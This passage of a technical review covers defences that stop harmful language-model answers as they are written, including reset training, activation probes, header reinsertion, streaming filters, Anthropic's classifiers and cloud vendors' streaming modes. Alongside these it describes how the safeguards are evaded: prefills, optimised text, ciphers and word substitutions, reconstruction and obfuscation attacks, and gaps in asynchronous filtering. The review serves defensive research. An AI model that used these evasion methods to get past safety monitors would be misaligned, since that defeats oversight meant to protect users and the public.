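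The main drawback of backtracking is delay. The models sometimes reset after a harmless opening, and in one published example the model refused a request, reset and refused it again. Training had never penalised a reset from one safe reply to another. On the harmful test prompts, resets delayed the first token that wasn't discarded by about a second and reduced the rate of useful output by about 12%. Slightly lowering the reset token's score removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

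### What encoded prompts might change

None of these studies reports separate results for encoded prompts, but the backtracking results give some reason for concern. Optimised text in the prompt succeeded against the reset model 16.5% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a supplied opening, even though only a supplied opening guarantees that the answer starts harmfully. Zhang and colleagues speculate that the strange text takes the model outside the conditions it was trained for. A cipher or an unusual acronym puzzle could do the same.

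Whether recovery training works against disguised requests may depend on the language of the answer. Haiku answered the acronym prompt in plain English, so its half-written instructions would have looked much like the harmful openings in recovery examples. If a model learns to react to its own text, the training could carry over to such prompts. An answer in a cipher would look quite different. Li and colleagues found that extra refusal training in plain English barely affected how often their model answered harmful requests in a cipher, and recovery training in plain English may not carry over to ciphers either.

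To find out, researchers could take a model that has learned a cipher and train it on recovery examples in plain English. They could then give it encoded requests and compare where it stops when it answers in English with where it stops when it answers in the cipher.

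## Reading the model's internal signals as it writes

Recovery training changes a model so that it stops itself. Other defences leave the model unchanged, monitor its internal activity as it writes and stop the answer when that activity indicates harm. In the acronym example, Haiku's features for making a bomb were active just before it wrote the first instruction, so a system monitoring them could in principle have stopped the answer before it contained anything useful.

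In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model, while adding almost no computation.

### Making the model judge its answer again

Chat software puts a few marker tokens, called the assistant header, before each of the model's replies. A safety-trained model has mostly learned to refuse at the start of a reply, right after this header. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that inserting the header again partway through a harmful answer often makes the model refuse. They built two defences on this finding.

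The first, called rethinking, needs no training:

1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far.
2. It adds the assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. It searches those tokens for a refusal.
4. If it finds one, the user gets the refusal and the answer ends. Otherwise the software discards the copy and the original answer continues.

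Rethinking probably works partly because a new turn has no half-finished sentence or list to complete, so Haiku is less likely to continue what it was writing.

The second version skips the trial continuation. The software inserts the header, reads the model's activity at one of the header's tokens in a middle layer and computes

P(harmful) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

As in the refusal-cliff probe, h is the model's activity, and w and b are learned. If w · h + b is 0, the probability is 50%, and if it is 3, the probability is about 95%. The software stops the answer if the probe classifies it as harmful.

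Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on about 30,000 answers, a third of them harmful, taking a reading every 25 tokens up to token 500. Its accuracy on held-out answers was above 99.5% for every model family they tried. Probes that read the last token of the answer itself did consistently worse.

In one example, the team also looked at features associated with refusal in Gemma-2. These features were almost inactive while the model continued a harmful answer, but became active on the inserted header. This is only supporting evidence, because the team found the features with a tool trained on the base version of Gemma-2, not the chat version.

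### How well the two versions work

The team needed long harmful texts to test the defences far into an answer. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, collected answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and gave the opening of each to other models as a prefill.

On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 25 tokens of prefill cut the open models' refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 required a longer prefill, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. With rethinking, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens. The researchers couldn't insert the header directly through Anthropic's interface, so they added an extra assistant message containing only the word "assistant".

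These are the results for Gemma-2-9B with 500 harmful tokens supplied. The last column covers harmless requests from XSTest that contain alarming words:

| Defence | AdvBench, stopped | HEx-PHI, stopped | XSTest, wrongly refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery examples | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
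| Separate filter (Granite Guardian) | 99.6% | 95.6% | 8.6% |
| Rethinking | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Header probe | 100% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

The probe stayed close to 100% in all the open models, even after 2,500 tokens. It also raised few false alarms on seven ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Its highest rate was 1.8%, on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the others were at most 0.3%. Rethinking's false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.6%.

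In the XSTest column, the 14.0% is the share of harmless requests that Gemma refuses by itself, while the 0.4% includes only the probe's alarms. Adding the probe would not remove the model's existing refusals.

The prefill results may also flatter the probe, because the jailbroken GPT model that wrote the test prefills had written its harmful training examples too. The probe could have learned that model's style as well as signs of harm. Attacks through the prompt are a better test, since the model under attack then writes the harmful answer itself. The team used four, one that adds optimised text to the request and three that reword it automatically, and ran a check every 25 tokens. The table shows average success rates on 50 AdvBench requests:

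| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Header probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The probe detects more than one model's style. The abstract reports an average attack success rate below 3%, but the rate for Qwen is higher than that here and reaches 8.0% on a second set of requests. The separate filter did better than the probe on four of the five models, so the probe's main advantage is speed. The probe takes about 25 milliseconds per check regardless of the answer's length, while a separate filter of similar size takes nearly 500 milliseconds to read 10,000 tokens.

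Here too, Ministral often failed to refuse when prompted to start a new turn, even though its internal activity at that turn's header usually indicated that the content was harmful. Rethinking can produce a refusal only if the model is already inclined to refuse.

Further training affects the defences differently. After 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, a version of Gemma that had learned from recovery examples refused only 10% of the time after a 100-token prefill, down from 90%. The header probe still caught more than 99% of prefill attacks after 1,000 steps, but it was less reliable against prompt attacks. An automatically evolved scenario got past it 42% of the time after 200 steps, up from 2% before the extra training. Providers would probably need to retest the probe each time they update the model.

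### Why harm is easier to detect later in an answer

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity at headers inserted at different depths in the answer. Immediately after the prompt, the activity for conversations with harmful answers overlapped heavily with the activity for harmless ones. As the answer grew longer, the two groups separated at the inserted header but became harder to tell apart at the answer's last token.

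The overlap at the start seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent many requests as harmful before they answer. The choice of prompts may explain the difference. Half of the harmless examples in *Any-Depth Alignment* came from a dataset built around jailbreaks, so they may have looked suspicious at first. The team also judged the overlap from a two-dimensional plot of the model's activity, which can hide differences that a probe would detect.

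Waiting could help even more when the prompt is encoded. The request may give only a faint signal of harm, but once the model has decoded it and begun to answer in plain English, the harmful content is in the text. A probe applied at that point doesn't have to decode anything, because the model's internal activity is much like the activity the probe was trained on, whichever encoding the user chose.

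This advantage depends on the model answering in plain language. In the cipher experiments described earlier, probes that scored about 99% on plain English scored about 80% on the cipher. A header probe trained on ordinary text might lose accuracy in the same way if the model also wrote its answer in the cipher.

### Harmful text between checks

A periodic check can't stop an answer until the next checkpoint. Suppose that the software checks after every C tokens and that the first check after the harm begins detects it. The number of harmful tokens the model has written by then is

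C × ⌈t_h ÷ C⌉ − t_h + 1

The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". With checks 100 tokens apart, harm that begins at token 12 runs for 89 tokens. The worst case is harm that begins at token 101, just after a check, and runs for 100 tokens, about 75 English words. If harm is equally likely to begin at any position, it runs for an average of 50.5 tokens, or 13 with checks every 25 tokens. Each missed check adds another full interval.

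Neither schedule would have checked Haiku's answer before the model refused at about token 20, because the first check would have come at token 25 or 100. Periodic checks help stop answers that would otherwise run for hundreds of tokens, but they can't shorten a delay of one sentence near the start.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a few harmful tokens may reach the user before the cut-off. They count a prompt attack as failed if any check detects it, however late, so their success rates don't reflect those tokens.

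Checking more often takes more computation. A probe check takes about as long as writing one token, so if the software runs the checks one after another, checking every 100 tokens adds about 1% to the writing time and checking every 25 adds 4%. Rethinking, with 20 trial tokens per check, adds 20% and 80%. A provider could instead hold back each batch of text until its check is complete. The user would then not see any batch that the check caught, but would receive the answer in bursts.

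### Reading every token

A probe that reads the answer's own tokens has no intervals to wait through, but the activity at any single token mostly serves to predict the next word. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, address this by giving the detector a memory. Their module, developed at Alibaba, has 20 million parameters and updates a running record of the risk after each token:

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate

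The candidate combines the model's current activity with part of the old memory. A number z between 0 and 1 sets how far the memory moves towards the candidate. If one entry in the memory is 0.2 and the candidate is 0.8, a z of 0.1 raises the entry to 0.26 and a z of 0.5 raises it to 0.5. The module learns to produce a large z when the evidence is clear. It also extends each change in the same direction to anticipate rising risk. When the module is in use, this adds only 1/2048 of the change, so it can hardly matter.

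The training examples had one label per answer and didn't mark where any harm began. Li and colleagues therefore trained the module to classify the first 10 tokens of every answer as harmless and to match the answer's label on the last 10. Two further loss terms penalized fluctuations in the score and drops after it had risen.

This made a large difference to detection during the answer. The paper uses the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of harmful answers caught (recall):

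F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On prompts from WildGuard, the memory scored 0.84 without the special training and 0.85 with it when the final token decided the verdict. When a single alarm anywhere in the answer was enough to flag it, the scores were 0.51 without the training and 0.83 with it. A detector can therefore classify finished answers accurately and still be of little use for stopping them midway.

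The training may make it harder to close the timing gap, because an answer that becomes harmful at token 8, like Haiku's, would teach the module to treat the answer's first harmful tokens as harmless.

Kelp cut the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0% and slowed writing by about 2%. To calculate this reduction, the researchers replaced every flagged answer with a standard refusal, including the text written before the alarm. The result therefore measures how many harmful answers Kelp caught, but not how much a user would have read before the alarm.

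*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) provides the clearest evidence on timing. The Reflection AI team attached a small probe with a memory to the company's model Beam. They divided long conversations into passages, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled the passages separately. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 83.3% for a similar probe without a memory.

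Alfano and colleagues then compared the first alarm with the first passage labelled harmful:

| First alarm | Harmful conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful passage | 279 | 10% |
| Within it | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

In more than a quarter of the conversations, the probe missed the first harmful passage and caught a later one. The counts include harmful requests as well as harmful answers, and they don't show how many tokens passed before an alarm. Some of the early alarms may have been correct, because the team found that many supposedly harmless passages that set off the probe seemed to contain harm.

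Labeling passages separately also helped the probe locate harm. In a matched comparison on the model's own output, the probe scored 0.86 with passage labels and 0.61 with one label per conversation, where 0.5 is chance. The single label worked slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm.

Reflection AI's system sends a token to the user only after the probe has scored it, so an alarm can stop the text before the user sees it. With 64 users at once, this reduced throughput by 4.8%, or by 0.6% when the probe had its own processor.

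### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind probes that Google has deployed in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the prompt, so a probe that misses a request can't catch the answer later. The team didn't test whether the probes could flag an answer partway through.

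The study is still relevant to answers in progress because it shows that a probe can miss a short harmful part of a long text if it averages its score over the whole text. Suppose 10 consecutive tokens score 5 each and the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.94, which looks harmless. Google's preferred probe computes a weighted average over each run of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, which here is 5. The simple averaging probe missed 99.1% of attacks hidden in long prompts, while the preferred probe missed 3.0%. Cunningham and colleagues also smooth probe scores over neighbouring tokens in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

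The preferred probe did much worse on some other attacks. It missed 26.3% of those that developed over several turns and 42.5% of requests that another model had put into a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, missed 20.7% of the stories but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the roughly 8% of prompts it was unsure about to Gemini.

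### Encoded prompts and attackers who adapt

None of these studies reports a separate result for text in a cipher or an acronym:

| Defence | Attacks tested | Did attackers adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Any-Depth Alignment | Prefills, optimised text, automatic rewording, further training of the model | No |
| Kelp | Existing sets of adversarial prompts, including requests placed in images | No |
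| Reflection AI's probe | Automated attacks on Beam, recorded and replayed | No |
| Gemini probes | Known jailbreaks, long prompts, several turns, requests woven into stories | The paper reports no significant protection against adaptive attacks |

Requests placed in images are the closest thing to an encoding, because the model has to read the words from a picture. Kelp's streaming F1 score on these was 0.80 with its default image model, compared with 0.83 and 0.92 on the two sets of text prompts. The base models and the data also differed, so the lower score may have little to do with the requests being in images.

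Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues on services that let customers train a model further. In that study, probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did. This supports the idea that a model's internal activity can reveal a request that a text filter can't read, but it doesn't show how soon a probe would stop the answer.

The attacks were not adapted to the probe, which probably matters more for the headline figures. Reflection AI's probe reduced the rate of successful, unflagged attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacking system ran against Beam without the probe and got no feedback on what triggered it. Even so, at least one recorded attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. Most alarms also came before the answer began, so the 0.56% mainly reflects how well the probe recognises harmful requests. An encoding would be most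 likely to weaken that recognition.

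## Separate filters that check the answer as it streams

A probe requires access to the model's internal activity. A separate filter needs only the text, so a company can put one around a model it rents from another provider. But checking the text takes time, and the model keeps generating more in the meantime. How much harmful text reaches the user depends on when the filter checks and whether the service shows text before the filter has approved it.

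### The cost of checking late

A filter has the most information if it waits for the complete answer. Suppose a model writes an 800-token answer at 80 tokens per second. If the service shows the text as the model writes it, the user has the whole answer before the check begins. If the service holds the text back until the answer is complete, the user sees nothing for 10 seconds, even if the answer is harmless.

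Checking while the model writes reduces both costs. Let the filter check after every k tokens, let the model write r tokens per second, and let each check last d seconds. In the worst case, the harm begins just after a check. The model then writes k harmful tokens before the next check starts and another r × d while it runs, so

harmful tokens that pass ≤ k + r × d

With k = 50, r = 80 and d = 0.25, k + r × d is 50 + 20 = 70 tokens, or about 50 words. The earlier formula for periodic probes left out r × d because a probe check takes only about as long as writing one token.

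A service can remove the remaining exposure by always holding back the latest 70 tokens. The answer then starts 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875 seconds later and arrives at its normal speed. Holding each batch of 50 until it passes costs the same in the worst case, since the first token of a batch waits 0.625 seconds for the batch to fill and 0.25 seconds for the check. For an 800-token answer that is harmful from the first token, the options compare as follows:

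| When the filter checks | When the user sees the text | Harmful tokens shown | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | As the model writes it | 800 | None |
| At the end | After the check | 0 | About 10 seconds |
| Every 50 tokens | As the model writes it | 70 | None |
| Every 50 tokens | 70 tokens behind the model | 0 | 0.875 seconds |

The last two rows apply only if the filter detects the harm at its first check. Each missed check lets another k tokens through, so one miss raises the total from 70 to 120, and the buffer would have to add 1.5 seconds to contain them. If the filter never detects the harm, a buffer of any length won't help. With encoded prompts, missed checks may matter more than the interval or the filter's speed.

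Checking more often also has a limit. The model writes a batch of 12 tokens in 0.15 seconds. If each check takes 0.25 seconds and the service runs only one check at a time, the checks fall behind.

### Filters that judge every token

Most filters are trained on complete answers and do worse on unfinished ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to classify complete answers, then had it classify the partial answer after every token. It still caught 98.4% of the harmful answers but also flagged 36.8% of the harmless ones.

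Repeated checking is probably part of the reason, because each check gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Checks on the same answer aren't independent, so the true figure would rise more slowly.

The team trained its alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, on unfinished text. The monitor reads the prompt and the answer so far and gives each new token a harm score. Training it required a label for every token, which is hard to get. The researchers had a language model label whole sentences, and in each harmful sentence they marked content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the rest as harmless. This produced about 29,000 labelled pairs of prompts and answers. They had earlier tried looking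 for words on which an uncensored model and a safety-trained version of it differed, and then asking a strong language model to mark the harmful words, but neither method gave reasonable labels.

The rule is crude, because an innocent noun in a harmful sentence gets the same label as a dangerous one. To give the monitor some sense of the whole answer, the team added a second scorer during training, which judges the complete text. A further loss term, −ln(agreement), links the two:

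agreement = 1 − c + c × m

Here c is the probability that the complete answer is harmful, and m is the highest score of any single token. If c is 0.9 and m is 0.2, agreement is 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. If m rises to 0.9, agreement is 0.91 and the loss falls to 0.09. When c is 0, agreement is 1 regardless of the token scores, so the term penalises missed harm but not false alarms. Consistent with this, when the largest monitor (7 billion parameters) was trained with the term, the share of harmful answers it caught rose from 92.4% to 97.2%, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 99.0% to 97.1%.

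On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of an answer, or roughly 75 words, since the harmful answers in the dataset average a little over 400 words. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within their first 10% and more than 80% within their first 30%. Li and colleagues measured from the start of the answer, so these figures don't show the delay between the first harmful token and the stop. Harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the answers, which suggests that some appeared before the monitor stopped them.

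An operator can set how many tokens the monitor must score as harmful before it stops an answer. As the team raised this number, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. A higher number also lets more harmful tokens through before the monitor stops a harmful answer.

Even a small false-alarm rate is a problem when nearly all traffic is harmless. The largest monitor wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers in testing. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 answers it would catch 97 of the 100 harmful ones and interrupt about 2,280 harmless ones, so about 24 of every 25 alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because more than a third of the harmless answers in the dataset were replies to harmful prompts.

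### Alarms that come before the harm

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, examined when such filters first flag harm. They chose 300 answers in which the unsafe passage was easy to locate, had people mark the unsafe tokens, and took the first marked token as the onset of harm, t_h. They then recorded where three filters first flagged harm: the Streaming Content Monitor, their own NExT-Guard, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a token-level filter from Alibaba's Qwen team.

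The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to fire before any unsafe content appeared. NExT-Guard's alarms much more closely followed the distribution of the points where humans marked unsafe content as starting. Fang and colleagues attribute the early alarms to training on token labels, which they think teaches a filter to react to isolated keywords. In several of their examples, Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly stopped an answer.

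An early alarm isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because all 300 answers became unsafe and the alarm would have kept the harmful part from the user. The Streaming Content Monitor also reads the prompt, so it may have recognised a harmful request before the answer became harmful. The onset study included no harmless answers, which would have shown whether a filter was reacting to keywords. It also compared the overall distributions of alarms and onsets, without giving rates, so a close match doesn't guarantee that each alarm came near the onset in its own answer.

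NExT-Guard itself needs no token labels. It starts from a filter for complete answers and uses features from inside it, similar to those that Anthropic traced in Haiku. Each feature gets a score based on how differently it behaves on unsafe and safe examples:

s = (mean activity on unsafe − mean activity on safe) ÷ (spread on unsafe + spread on safe)

The spread is the standard deviation. A feature that averages 2.0 on unsafe text and 0.4 on safe text, with spreads of 0.5 and 0.3, scores 1.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. At every token, it multiplies each feature's activity by its score, adds the results and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

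NExT-Guard's F1 score averaged 84.3 across three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best rival streaming filter, a smaller Qwen3Guard-Stream model. The whole lead came from one set, on which NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and its rival scored 63.7. On the other two, NExT-Guard was 0.2 points better and 3.4 points worse. Its advantage in accuracy may therefore depend on the kind of answer. The timing results come from the team that built NExT-Guard.

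### Asking for a second judgement

A harmless answer can contain an alarming word long before its meaning is clear. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of a filter that blocks the text at the word "overdose" although the answer is about preventing one. Their system follows each alarm with a second check:

1. Qwen3Guard-Stream judges each token as usual.
2. If it flags a token, a second version of the same filter predicts in summary how the answer will continue.
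3. The second version reasons about the text so far together with the predicted text and gives its own verdict.
4. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

To train the second version, the team cut answers off at random points and had GPT-4o write the predictions and the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each prediction with the real continuation, and the team discarded poor matches. They also trained the first filter further to improve its detection of jailbreaks. Testing the two changes separately, with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream protecting GPT-4o, gave these averages:

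| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Sensitive but harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| With further training only | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| With the second check only | 17.1% | 7.1% |
| With both (FreoStream) | 12.5% | 7.2% |

The second check removed about three quarters of the false alarms and let only slightly more attacks through. The further training accounts for the improvement against attacks. Wang and colleagues credit a technique that takes the safety-related part of what the filter learns from the reasoning examples. In their formula, however, that part is a multiple of the ordinary safety gradient g:

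update = g + c × g = (1 + c) × g

Each update to the first filter therefore has the same direction as an update from ordinary safety training, and the reasoning examples change only the update's size. The gain may come mainly from extra training on safety data, which included prompts rewritten as jailbreaks.

One of the four attacks in the test disguises words in both the request and the answer, which makes it the most relevant to encoded prompts. It succeeded 27.4% of the time against FreoStream, while the others succeeded between 2.3% and 10.2%. A filter of the same size that waited for the complete answer let 73.3% of these disguised attacks through, so seeing more text evidently doesn't help a filter that can't interpret the disguise.

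The second check also adds to the delay before the service acts. The model continues to write while the check runs, and the second filter may write up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict. If that took two seconds, a model writing 80 tokens per second would produce another 160 tokens after the first alarm. A service could hold those tokens back, but then false alarms would also pause the answer.

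### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers target a narrower range of harms, mainly assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemicals.

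The 2025 version combined a prompt filter with the streaming answer filter described at the start. According to Anthropic, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest to break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most of the questions in a test.

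Later tests revealed two general weaknesses. A reconstruction attack splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless separately, and the model puts them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model writes its answer in disguised language, which can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with very hard science questions, and accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. By the earlier formula for the jailbreak tax, those are losses of 56% and 34%. The researchers worry that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

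### Why the filter needs the prompt and the answer

When the model answers an encoded request in plain English, a filter that reads the answer, like a probe, doesn't have to decode anything. If tea is again the forbidden subject, even a filter too weak to solve a time-lock puzzle can recognize it from the words "To make tea."

Suppose the prompt tells the model to call tea "paint" and water "primer". The answer might begin "Heat the primer, then add the paint". A filter that reads only the answer would classify this as decorating advice, however long it waited. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt, which explains what the words stand for.

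The exchange classifier can also catch a request that the model pieces together as it answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks often became detectable once the answer had begun, because the reassembled fragments resembled ciphers that the prompt filter had already learned to block. They could therefore use that filter as an exchange classifier without special training. The filter still can't recognize the request until the model writes the revealing text, so the user may have received part of the answer by then, unless the service holds it back.

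### Making the exchange classifier affordable

The researchers tested each design by paying people to break it. Testers had to find one method for getting detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that answered more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. These are the results for four designs:

| Design | Cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
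|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt for the exchange classifier than for separate filters, although the counts in the table give a ratio closer to 2.1. The ratio is uncertain because testers found only two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts. At the rate for separate filters, they would have found about four, so the difference could be luck. The designs also protected different Claude models. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, a rate about 2.3 times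 lower than that of separate filters.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older pair of filters, because a larger model had to read every answer. The researchers reduced this by checking in two stages. The first stage uses little compute and screens every exchange, then sends only the suspicious ones to the larger model. A false alarm in the first stage leads to another check instead of a refusal, so the first stage can be oversensitive. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where the first stage checks only whether the content concerns biology.

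The January 2026 system uses a probe as the first stage. By the researchers' estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. There the system combines both scores:

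final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the pair let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of separate classifiers.

The system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone and about 29 times less than the older pair of filters. It refused 0.05% of production queries, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the original 2025 system's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the newer implementation of the 2025 design in the table, which refused 0.073%.

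Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a way to make the system answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. That result has limits, because testers in the paid programme had also found no such method against the two-stage system without a probe, and experts outside the programme then broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

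### Training a probe not to fire too soon

The probe in this system has to decide when an answer has become harmful, although its training examples have only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose that two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared paragraph. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's contribution to the loss by its current harm score z:

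weight of token t = exp(z_t) ÷ Σ exp(z_u)

The sum covers all the tokens the probe scores in the exchange. If three tokens score −3, −3 and 3, the last gets 99.5% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. But if it scores even one token in a harmless exchange as clearly harmful, that token gets nearly all the weight and training penalises the mistake heavily. This suits a streaming filter, because one such score is enough to stop an answer.

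The probe also averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token can't cause an alarm. Averaging delays detection a little. If every token scores −4 before the harm begins and 4 afterwards, the average doesn't rise above zero until the ninth harmful token. In use, the system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which needs less memory but causes a similar lag.

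If a service shows text immediately, a filter that raises the alarm a little early may be worth some false alarms. If the service holds back enough text to cover the lag, a filter that waits for clear evidence can be just as safe and interrupt fewer harmless answers. The published tests don't show how long the lag is in practice. In the tests on recorded exchanges, an alarm anywhere in the answer counted as a successful defence, which Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge may underestimate the attack success rate.

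### What deployed services do

Amazon and Microsoft let customers choose between holding text back for filtering and showing it immediately. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the two modes for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. In the default, synchronous mode, Bedrock holds each chunk of text until the filter has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background, so a user may receive harmful text before the filter blocks the chunks that follow. Bedrock also can't mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode.

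Microsoft's service for OpenAI models works similarly. By default, it releases text in chunks that have passed the filter. With asynchronous filtering, Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a signal only "within a ~1,000-character window" of the harmful content. At about four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, or three seconds of output at 80 tokens per second. Haiku's instructions and the late refusal that followed them would both have fit within that window.

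In one example in the documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service sends them token by token, then issues a single verdict on nearly 1,000 characters and stops. The filter was checking for copyrighted text, but the example shows how much a user can receive before an asynchronous filter returns a verdict.

When Microsoft (2023) introduced asynchronous filtering, customers had to apply to use it, and the company restricted it to approved uses such as summarisation and writing assistance. By April 2026 it was available to all customers. Microsoft recommends the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries and suggests asynchronous filtering for internal development tools and creative writing.

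The interval between checks also varies. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default of 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, for Bedrock's agents, which use a model to carry out tasks. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the manual for software that passes messages between applications and models, uses a 50-token buffer as its example. Larger buffers need fewer checks but may delay a block. Kong's software checks only the prompt by default, so it doesn't filter answers unless the customer changes the setting.

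A filter may also fail to run. Microsoft stated in its 2024 documentation that if the filtering system was down or couldn't finish in time, the request would still complete without filtering. Applications could detect this from an error message attached to the answer.

When one of Anthropic's filters stops an answer partway, the application receives a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation, according to Anthropic's documentation. The application must then remove or reword the message that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation. Otherwise it will keep getting refusals, so a user can't just ask the model to continue from where the filter stopped it.

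Retracting text is harder than withholding it. Microsoft advises developers to remove harmful text from the screen if an asynchronous filter flags it after it has appeared. But someone who calls the service from their own program receives the tokens directly and can ignore the flag, so removal protects only people who use an application that someone else controls.
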